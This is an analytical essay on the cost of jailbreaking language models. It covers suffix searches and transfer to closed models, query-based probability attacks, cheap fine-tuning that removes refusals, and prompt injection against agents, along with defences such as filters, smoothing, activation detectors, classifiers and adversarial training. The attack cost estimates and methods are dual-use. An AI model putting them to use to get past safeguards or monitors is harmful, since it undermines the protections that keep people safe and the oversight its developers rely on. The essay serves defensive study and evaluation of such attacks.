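Anyone who downloads an open model can run these searches on it, but they can also retrain it, which usually makes a search unnecessary. In Schwinn and colleagues' test, 50 steps of retraining were enough to break Llama-2 on most requests. Training takes about 6N FLOPs per token, counting both the forward and the backward pass. For a model with 7 billion parameters and an assumed 4,000 tokens per step, 50 steps take 8.4 × 10^15 FLOPs, or 1.4 GPU-minutes. BEAST spends about a minute on every request, so retraining takes less compute for two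 or more requests, though it needs more memory.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also found in practice that basic techniques can cheaply remove an open model's refusal training, according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Users can switch off any separate monitoring, and the developer can't patch a copy that someone else is running.

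Attackers can jailbreak some open models without retraining them. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in *Security Stress Test* (2026) and found that attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every area tested. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged, so no computing was needed to search for a new one.

A suffix search is more useful when another company hosts the open model, because the attacker can search on a downloaded copy and send the finished prompt to the hosted one. If the two copies and their system prompts are identical, the suffix should work about equally well on both. But companies often adapt open models, and *Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes found on a base model stopped working after LoRA, which retrains a model by adjusting a small set of added weights.

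### The price of one success on a closed model

An attacker can't compute gradients on a closed model. The usual approach is to run the search on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the target, and hope that the suffix transfers. The average price of a success is then

cost per success = (S + Q) / p

where S is the cost of the search for one prompt, Q is the cost of trying that prompt on the target, and p is the transfer rate, the share of finished prompts that work there. Q includes the provider's fees, the time spent checking replies and the cost of replacing suspended accounts.

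Suppose a data-centre GPU rents for $3 an hour, or 5 cents a minute, and Q is 25 cents. Both figures are assumed round numbers, and real prices vary a lot. The table compares an hour-long search with two faster ones, at a high and a low transfer rate.

| Search time per prompt | S | Cost per success at p = 80% | Cost per success at p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | $3.00 | $4.06 | $162.50 |
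| One minute | $0.05 | $0.38 | $15.00 |
| One second | $0.001 | $0.31 | $12.54 |

Cutting the search from an hour to a minute lowers the price by a factor of about 11 at either transfer rate. The price falls by less than the 60-fold cut in search time because Q stays the same. Cutting the search from a minute to a second lowers the price by only 16%. Raising the transfer rate from 2% to 4% would halve the price, so an attacker who already has a one-minute search gains far more from a better surrogate than from a faster search.

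A low transfer rate also makes the attack more visible to the provider. At 2%, a success takes 50 attempts on average, and the provider can see all of them, but it can't see the search. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes safeguards that refuse a broader range of requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. With a policy like that, p can fall as failed attempts add up.

Speed matters even less for a universal suffix, because one search can serve many requests. Liao and Sun's universal search took six hours, which would cost $18 at the assumed price. Spread over 100 requests, that is 18 cents each, which is less than Q.

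The formula also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. If the target resists a whole class of suffixes, every attempt with that class may fail, making the real price infinite. This may explain the 15% plateau that Ehghaghi and colleagues found when they moved prompts from a small Qwen model to a larger one, although their searches were very short.

### How often suffixes transfer

In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and reported success rates of 87.9% on GPT-3.5, 53.6% on GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude 2. With a one-minute search and the prices assumed above, a success would have cost 34 cents on GPT-3.5 and about $14 on Claude 2. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain why the suffixes worked well on OpenAI's models and poorly on Anthropic's. Zou and colleagues counted some attacks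 as successful if any one of several prompts worked, so the success rate per attempt could be lower.

Later researchers found transfer much less reliable. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested it among 13 open models and got inconsistent results. Models whose safety training used comparisons between better and worse replies were extremely hard to break, even when the search ran directly on them. Models trained only to imitate example replies were highly vulnerable, and most suffixes found on them also worked on new kinds of requests. But Ehghaghi and colleagues found that, among the Tulu3 versions, the one trained only to imitate examples was the most resistant, so the training method can't be the whole explanation.

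The choice of surrogate also affects how well an attack transfers. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2, which has stronger safety training, worked better on a Qwen model than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama. This is only one pair of models, but if the pattern is general, suffixes would transfer less well to a closed model with stronger safety training than any available surrogate.

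Even closely related models may not share weaknesses. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* tests a different kind of attack, in which the adversarial text is hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page. A universal suffix optimised with standard GCG on a defended version of Llama-3-8B never worked on a defended version of Llama-3.1-8B. Given the margin of error, the true success rate could be anywhere from zero to 1.9%. At 1.9%, a success would cost about $16 with a one-minute search.

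Attacks have mostly done poorly on closed models newer than GPT-3.5. *TAO-Attack* describes a universal suffix from Vicuna-7B that succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The suffix also did better than earlier methods on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models, but the paper reports that success rates there "remain low". BEAST and RAILS reached success rates of at most 12% on GPT-4 Turbo.

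Rajput and Subramanyam had more success against GPT-4o, which their generated suffixes broke on 45% of requests, with 100 suffixes allowed per request. Their generator had learned from three model families, whereas a rival generator's success on GPT-4o depended heavily on which open models had supplied its training suffixes. If the 100 attempts were independent, each would have about a 0.6% chance of working. Generating the suffixes takes a fraction of a second, so S is practically zero and nearly all the money goes on attempts. At 25 cents per attempt, a success costs about $42. An attacker who checks replies automatically and never loses an account might pay only a cent per attempt, which would bring the cost of a success below $2.

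In a September 2026 CyberScoop interview, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, Matt Fredrikson discussed jailbreaks found on small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". Fredrikson co-invented GCG and runs Gray Swan, whose public contests to break AI systems have drawn more than 15,000 people. CyberScoop's summary of the interview gives no success rates, models or dates, and its description also fits the 2023 results. The interview is good evidence that jailbreaks have transferred to leading models, but it doesn't help estimate p for today's models.

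All the closed models in these transfer experiments are several generations old, so the transfer rate to the flagship models of late 2026 is unknown. The trend suggests it is low.

### Searching with the target's own probabilities

An attacker doesn't have to rely on transfer if the provider reveals enough about the model's predictions. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, start from the fact that GCG needs gradients only for its shortlist. The probabilities of the target string's tokens are enough to choose the winner. Their search works roughly as follows:

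1. Make thousands of random one-token changes to the most promising prompts so far.
2. Score them all with an open model on the attacker's own hardware.
3. Send only the best few to the closed model and calculate their exact loss.
4. Add the best of these to the list of promising prompts and repeat.

The open model can be a poor surrogate for the deployed model because it only has to rank candidates better than chance. In the main experiment, the open model was the base version of Mistral 7B, which has no safety training.

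Hayase and colleagues tested whether the search could make a model output an exact harmful string. Prompts optimised on Vicuna-13B all failed when sent to Vicuna-7B. When the search could also use Vicuna-7B's probabilities, with Vicuna-13B still as a guide, it succeeded 38.8% of the time. On a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that continues text instead of chatting, they got the model to output 79.6% of 574 strings for at most 10 cents each in fees, and 86% for at most 20 cents each. The fees totalled $80.

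Those prices understate how hard the search was. For 28% of the strings, the hand-designed starting prompt worked without any search. When Hayase and colleagues started from random text, they succeeded on only two of 20 strings. The fees also leave out the attacker's computing. Each round scored 8,192 candidates on the local model, which takes about 46 seconds for 40-token inputs at the usual rate. Ten rounds would cost about 38 cents in GPU rental, compared with an average of 14 cents in fees.

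Making a model produce an exact string doesn't help an attacker get dangerous information, because the attacker already knows what the string says. It matters more when the model's output controls other software, as in Hayase and colleagues' example of a malicious call to a plugin.

The search needs the probability of any token the attacker chooses, even an unlikely one. OpenAI stopped providing these probabilities directly for text in the prompt around September 2023. Hayase and colleagues could still reconstruct them from other features of the interface, at a higher price, until OpenAI changed those features in March 2024. In May 2024 a slower method still worked, but it would have made the attack much more expensive.

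An attacker who sees only text can't measure small improvements. Two prompts that both get a refusal look equally bad, even if one makes the target string a thousand times more likely. Restricting access to probabilities therefore makes both this kind of search and Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search much harder. It doesn't stop PAIR or other attacks that learn from the wording of replies, and it doesn't prevent attacks from transferring from other models. AISI warns that letting customers fine-tune a closed model may also introduce weaknesses that are difficult to fix.

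### The effort needed to break current systems

Government testers usually report effort in hours of expert work. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older system with a publicly known method. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both attacks were universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. AISI had by then found at least one universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

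The improvement was uneven. Basic, widely available attacks still broke some recent systems, and the same system could be much easier to break on requests unrelated to biology. More capable models weren't noticeably safer. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, and AISI attributes most of the variation to how much work companies put into their defences.

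Experts can still jailbreak deployed models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had given them. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), produced for FAR.AI, measures the effort of finding a jailbreak in dollars. The team made 1,000 jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random and ran them on four flagship models in July 2026. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average of $58 each, and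 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average of $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

They also estimated what an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak would pay. The estimate is similar to the formula above, with an added cost for checking that a jailbreak is reliable:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

Confirming that a candidate meets the 75% standard takes 103 attempts, so a careful attacker first makes eight and drops the candidate if fewer than half succeed. By this estimate, breaking Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 in four of the five areas, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581. In biology, the test found no universal jailbreak for either model. Wherever the test found none, Timm and colleagues put the cost at $14,200 or more.

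That limit probably exaggerates the gap between the models, because it stays the same when an attacker screens candidates instead of running all 103 attempts on each, while the other prices fall by a factor of 5 to 11. If nearly every candidate failed the first eight attempts, the limit with screening would be about 8/103 of $14,200, or $1,100. This is still at least five times the price for Grok 4.5 and about two to four times the price for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the areas where those models failed.

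Skill made a large difference on the two weaker models. When experts chose the combinations, 385 of 500 jailbreaks (77%) were universal for Grok 4.5 and 231 (46%) for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% for random combinations. The experts' versions also failed completely on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the work, notes that the prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not its market price.

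Finding no universal jailbreaks in this test is weak evidence that a model is secure. The test found none for GPT-5.5 either, although AISI's experts had found one earlier. OpenAI may have improved the safeguards between the two tests. But Timm and colleagues also left out every attack that adapts to the target's responses or internals, including GCG, while a human tester can change approach after each failure. Their prices are therefore a baseline for a suffix search to beat, and don't show how well one would do on these models.

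Developers' own figures suggest that successful attacks now take more attempts. In tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, so an attacker would need nearly five times as many attempts. These figures cover only the models' refusals, and separate classifiers may block some of the remaining replies. The GPT-6 Astra system card also describes retesting the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. If other developers do the same, attackers will have less time to reuse a prompt before it stops working.

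Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports attack success rates for some of the newest models. On requests for help with chemical weapons, a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards and a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's. If attempts were independent, a success would take about 18 attempts on average for the first model and 71 for the second. At the 25 cents per attempt assumed earlier, that would cost about $4 and $18. These costs exclude the many hours people spent inventing the attacks, which Gray Swan takes from public competitions.

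### Suffixes compared with written attacks

Suffix search is automatic and takes little skill once someone has published the code. The main alternatives are attacks in ordinary language, written by people or by other models. These don't require access to the target model's weights or output probabilities. In the equal-compute tests on small open models, both templates and PAIR used much less compute than GCG to succeed on half the requests.

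Written attacks can also continue over several messages, while a suffix usually has to work in one. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares the two formats on 15 closed models. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.7% against GPT-5.4, while longer conversations succeeded 11.2% and 24.7% of the time. Three Amazon models, however, resisted conversations better than single messages. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but that shouldn't much affect the comparison between formats.

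Expert time is expensive, but an expert's universal jailbreak can serve many requests. At an assumed $100 an hour, the seven hours that AISI needed for the better-defended system would cost $700. If the jailbreak worked on all of 100 requests, at 25 cents each, the total would be $7.25 per request. A one-minute search for each request costs 30 cents per attempt, so it would be cheaper only if its transfer rate were above about 4%. For the system that took ten minutes to break, the transfer rate would have to be above 72%. With 1,000 requests, the threshold for the better-defended system rises to about 32%.

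AI-written attacks may remove much of the cost of expert labor. OpenAI already uses automated attackers to test its own models, and Fredrikson's interview also covered training AI attackers by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures. Such an attacker would run as automatically as a suffix search and could work through an ordinary chat window.

The danger of an attack depends only partly on how quickly someone can find it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability an attacker gains, the range of requests they work on and how easy they are to use. By those criteria, a suffix that took a minute to find but works on only one request would presumably rank well below a universal jailbreak that took an expert all day.

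## How defences change the price, and how defenders use cheap attacks

A defence can raise the price of a success, (S + Q) / p, by changing any of the three terms. It can raise S by making working suffixes rarer, so that the search takes longer. It can raise Q by getting the attacker's accounts suspended, or lower p by blocking finished prompts that would otherwise have worked. Defences also require extra computing and cause the system to refuse some harmless requests by mistake.

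### Filters for improbable text

A perplexity filter runs a reference language model over each prompt and rejects the prompt if the model assigns it too low a probability. This takes very little computing. A reference model the size of GPT-2 uses about 2.5 × 10^10 FLOPs to process a 100-token prompt, which is 0.5% of what a 7-billion-parameter model uses to process the same prompt and generate a 250-token reply.

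False alarms are probably the larger drawback, because code, rare languages and typing errors are also improbable text. A limit loose enough to avoid them stops few attacks. The limit that Boreiko and colleagues chose lowered GCG's success rate by only a few points. BEAST kept most of its success rate under Sadasivan and colleagues' filter and also got past one that Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) built for *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*.

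A filter therefore adds little time to an attack on a weakly protected model, where BEAST is already the faster search. It should add more on a well-protected model, where natural-text suffixes that work seem to be rare.

### Random changes and a vote

*SmoothLLM* (2023) describes a defence that relies on suffixes being fragile. The service makes N copies of the prompt, changes a random q% of the characters in each, gets a reply to every copy and checks each reply for a jailbreak. Then it takes a vote:

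V = 1 if (1/N) Σ JB(Qⱼ) > γ, and 0 otherwise

Here JB(Qⱼ) is 1 if the reply to copy Qⱼ is a jailbreak and 0 if it isn't, and γ is normally 1/2. The user gets one of the replies from the winning side. A list of refusal phrases is probably enough for the jailbreak check. On a harmless request, nearly every copy gets an answer, so an answer wins the vote.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) makes the fragility assumption precise by calling a suffix k-unstable if it always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. If a 100-character suffix has k = 5 and each character has a 10% chance of changing, only about 2% of copies will have fewer than five changes, so the attack has practically no chance of winning the vote. But the assumption is strict, and a jailbreak written in ordinary sentences can easily still work after five typing errors.

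The vote also widens the gap between attacks' success rates. With ten copies, an attack that survives in 20% of copies on average wins the vote 0.6% of the time, while one that survives in 80% wins 97% of the time.

The defender has to generate a reply to each of the ten copies, so every request, including harmless ones, costs about ten times as much to answer. An attacker who wants a suffix that still works after the prompt is altered could score each candidate on ten altered copies, which would turn a one-minute search into a ten-minute one. At the rental price assumed earlier, that would add 45 cents per prompt, though such suffixes may not exist.

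Altered prompts are also harder for the model to understand. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reports that changing characters works well against GCG and moderately well against PAIR, but reduces the model's ordinary performance too much. It proposes changes that keep the prompt's meaning.

### Detectors inside the model

A detector can also use the model's internal activations instead of the text. JBShield compares them with two directions, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaks, and flags a prompt only if both match strongly enough. Its developers reported that adapted GCG attacks never succeeded against it on Llama-3-8B.

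Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, repeated the test with a GCG variant designed for this detector. In the main setting, the search produced suffixes for 88 of 100 requests, and 47 of those suffixes (53.4%) drew a harmful reply without being flagged. The weakness is in the detector's rule, since an attacker can escape detection by suppressing either signal.

Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens. This gives a list of 15 numbers, f, for each prompt. RTV then computes how far f lies from the typical values for ordinary prompts:

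d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

μ is the average list for a group of prompts and Σ describes how the 15 numbers vary together within that group. A deviation therefore counts for more in a number that normally varies little. RTV computes d for two groups, harmless requests and plain harmful ones, and flags a prompt that is far from both. It doesn't need to flag plain harmful requests, because the model already refuses most of them.

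With its threshold set to target a 5% false-alarm rate, RTV caught all 164 prompts made to beat JBShield. With a 1% target, it caught 81%. A new attack designed against RTV itself succeeded on 7% of requests.

Derya and Sunar report that this attack took 13 times as much computation, averaging 514.5 search steps instead of 39.6. The lower average apparently leaves out the 12 failed searches against JBShield, which alone would have pushed it above 70 if they had run to the 600-step limit. Including them at 600 steps each gives about 107 steps per request, which makes the increase fivefold. The number of steps per success rises 32-fold, from about 230 to 7,350.

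RTV needs almost no extra computing because it reads activations that the model computes anyway. False alarms are a bigger problem, since at a rate of 5%, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would flag 50,000 of them. RTV also caught only 58% of PAIR's prompts and 72% of AutoDAN's. JBShield caught more of both, but it needs examples of each kind of attack in advance. Derya and Sunar tested only one model, and a search of more than 600 steps might do better against RTV.

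### Separate classifiers

Many services run a classifier on the input, the output or both. These classifiers can be very small. PromptGuard, for example, has 86 million parameters, about 1% as many as a 7-billion-parameter chat model.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested four input classifiers on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks and the attacker hides instructions in the material it reads. They used a fixed attack that comes with the benchmark and an adaptive one, in which a language model keeps rewriting the hidden text in response to feedback. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

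| Classifier | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard, the most effective defence, stopped 29% of the adaptive attacks, and the rest needed about three and a half times as many attempts. It also roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed, which few customers would accept. PromptGuard had little effect on either ordinary work or the attacks.

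### Why a weak attack makes a defence look strong

Someone who tested PIGuard only with the fixed attack would have found it to be a perfect defence. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the fixed attack never worked even without a defence, so testing with it couldn't show whether a defence helped. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time with that agent.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including protective prompts, special training, classifiers and hidden checks. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

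Nasr and colleagues ran GCG, a gradient search, against only one defence, a protective prompt called RPO. GCG succeeded on 96% of requests, compared with 98% for an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. They consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. The study is therefore strong evidence against the defences but offers little basis for comparing fast suffix searches with other attacks, especially as it deliberately set no tight limit on computing.

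People did even better than the automated search. In a contest with more than 500 participants, at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search also tried. The search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. The comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search had one run, but the best individual also beat the search, succeeding in 75% of the scenarios.

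Fast attacks are particularly likely to make a defence look stronger than it is. If a defence increases the time needed to find a working suffix from one minute to 20, a one-minute test will make the defence look completely successful, even though the attack costs less than a dollar more. A fast attack may also search only a narrow range of text, as BEAST does, and miss working attacks outside that range.

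The fast generator AmpleGCG-Plus almost never broke a model defended with circuit breakers, but Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against the same defence on every HarmBench request they tried. The two tests used different requests and possibly different models, but these differences can hardly explain so large a gap.

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of GPUs can overcome it in a day. That is the right standard for a system that has to withstand a determined attacker. A defence that falls short of it can still deter casual attackers by making attacks harder, and Nasr and colleagues accept that classifiers are useful for this.

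### Training on attacks

A developer can also train the model to refuse under attack, which makes working suffixes rarer. Adversarial training looks for model parameters θ that do well against the worst attack δ on each request x:

min over θ of the average over x of [ max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ) ]

The inner maximum is an attack, and it has to be found anew as training changes the model. A suffix found against an earlier version may no longer work, and training on it teaches the model little. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, training on a fixed set of old attacks failed, while finding new attacks during training gave real protection, at least against attacks of the same type.

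The time per attack therefore decides whether the method is practical. For 100,000 training examples, one fresh attack per example and a GPU at $3 an hour, the attacks alone cost:

| Time per attack | GPU-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 100,000 | $300,000 |
| One minute | 1,667 | $5,000 |
| One second | 28 | $83 |

At an hour each, a single GPU would need more than 11 years. These times are for models with about 7 billion parameters. A model 100 times larger would multiply the figures in every row by about 100, so the hour-long attack would cost about $30 million and the one-second attack about $8,300.

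### From suffixes to embeddings

R2D2, a 2024 method from the team that built HarmBench, was the first to train a chat model successfully on GCG suffixes. It keeps a pool of suffixes and improves them by a few GCG steps at a time instead of running 500 steps from scratch.

R2D2 is still slow. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) measured 1,568 seconds for one R2D2 update on an Nvidia A100 with a batch of 256 examples. That is 6.1 seconds per example, or 170 GPU-hours for 100,000 examples.

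The paper's own method, CAT, attacks embeddings instead. It slightly shifts the embedding of every token in the request, over ten gradient steps, to make a harmful reply more likely. It then trains the model to refuse anyway, and mixes in ordinary conversations so that the model stays useful. An update with 64 examples took 3.2 seconds, or 0.05 seconds per example, so 100,000 examples take 1.4 GPU-hours. The paper reports a 299-fold reduction in computing over the whole training run, but the totals behind that figure don't match the batch sizes and step counts in the same table. The measured times give a reduction of about 120-fold per example.

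Training models to resist altered embeddings also helped them resist attacks that use real text, which wasn't obvious in advance. CAT made all the models more resistant on average to GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, although PAIR still often succeeded on two of them. A variant called CAPO, which needs no ordinary conversations, produced a small Phi-3 model on which all three attacks failed. The same training without the attacks made a Gemma model no more resistant, so the improvement came from including the attacks in training.

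These tests used only 40 requests, so even a model with no failures could have a true failure rate of about 7%. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to embedding attacks and its resistance to GCG, but their p-value implies that they compared only four models.

Both methods somewhat lowered the model's scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, CAT slightly more than R2D2. R2D2 also refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please", and harmful requests with that polite wording got through too. The model had apparently learned to refuse the blunt style of its training requests. The usual benchmarks didn't reveal this because they leave out the chat formatting. The weakness fits the earlier finding that a hand-written template alone could break R2D2.

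### Cheaper training in 2026

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, build on latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs the model's activations at a middle layer instead of its embeddings. To save computation, they keep the model itself fixed and train only a small correction to the activations at one layer, with at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model. They also run the attacks on a copy of the model that omits the 25% of feed-forward neurons that seem to matter least to the attack.

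They tested classifiers, not chat models. In the main test, the model decides whether a film review is positive and the attacker adds ten tokens to change its answer. The table gives GCG's success rate, followed by the compute per training step in TFLOPs:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| R2D2 | 58%, 3,750 | 35%, 331 | 19%, 162 |
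| CAT | 8%, 185 | 35%, 76 | 19%, 32 |
| LAT | 2%, 167 | 10%, 66 | 14%, 29 |
| New method | 15%, 140 | 26%, 39 | 33%, 20 |

The new method uses 30% less compute than LAT on average but protects less well on all three models. Accuracy on normal reviews stayed between 94% and 98%, at most three points below the untrained model's. The memory saving may matter more in practice. On the Qwen model, peak memory fell from 56 to 15 gigabytes, so the training can run on a much smaller GPU. There is little room to shrink the copy used for the attacks further. When He and colleagues removed half of the neurons instead of a quarter, GCG's success rate on Pythia rose from 33% to 89%.

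The success rates in the table are probably too low for every method, because the test attack was weak. It ran for ten steps with 128 candidates per step, or 0.5% of the evaluations in a standard GCG run. On Qwen, 500 random suffixes beat the new method 38% of the time, more often than GCG did. He et al. attribute this to a bias in the classifier that GCG didn't exploit, but a thorough search should do at least as well as random guessing.

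Training on disturbed activations is also not always a good substitute for training on real text. In another task the model checks whether two short passwords match, so ten extra tokens make up a large part of the input. GCG still succeeded 88% of the time after LAT and 52% after the new method, but only 4% after R2D2, so the compute-heavy training on actual suffixes was worthwhile in this case.

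### Who gains when attacks get cheaper

Howe and colleagues measured how the compute needed for attack and defence grows together. They trained classifiers with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters on GCG attacks, adding 200 new ones each round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones but more total compute. Without this training, larger models weren't reliably harder to fool, and a spam filter with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

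They then asked how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, and how that amount grows as the defender trains more. At every model size, doubling the defender's training compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed, so the attacker keeps the advantage if both sides double their compute. This advantage shrank as models grew. If that continues, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it, but this is an extrapolation from classifiers that are small by today's standards.

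This lets us estimate who benefits from a faster search. Suppose the compute needed for an attack grows as D^0.5, where D is the compute used for training. The exponent is invented, but it is below 1, like the measured ones. If both sides adopt a new search method that needs a tenth of the compute, a defender with the same compute budget can train on ten times as many attacks, so an attacker has to search 10^0.5, or 3.2, times as much. Each unit of search takes a tenth of the compute, so the total compute needed for an attack still falls by about two-thirds. If only the defender can use the new method, the compute needed for an attack rises 3.2-fold.

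Embedding attacks are close to the second case, since they can't be used in a chat window. Very fast text searches also help defenders more than the formula suggests. In the earlier example, cutting a search from a minute to a second hardly changed the attacker's cost on a closed model, but it cuts the defender's bill for 100,000 attacks 60-fold.

The fast attack used in training still has to resemble the attacks the model will face. In Howe and colleagues' tests, training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST. Training against random suffixes gave much less protection against GCG, especially for the larger models. Protection against suffixes also did not reliably carry over to adversarial text at the start of the prompt. Training on one kind of attack can even leave a model more vulnerable to another, as with the Qwen model that became easier to break with GCG after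 safety training on attacks in ordinary language.

Developers can test a model with a different attack from the one they trained it on. Running GCG for an hour on each of 200 requests costs about $600 at the rental price assumed here. Any company that can train a large model can also afford an adaptive attack or a few days of an expert's time.
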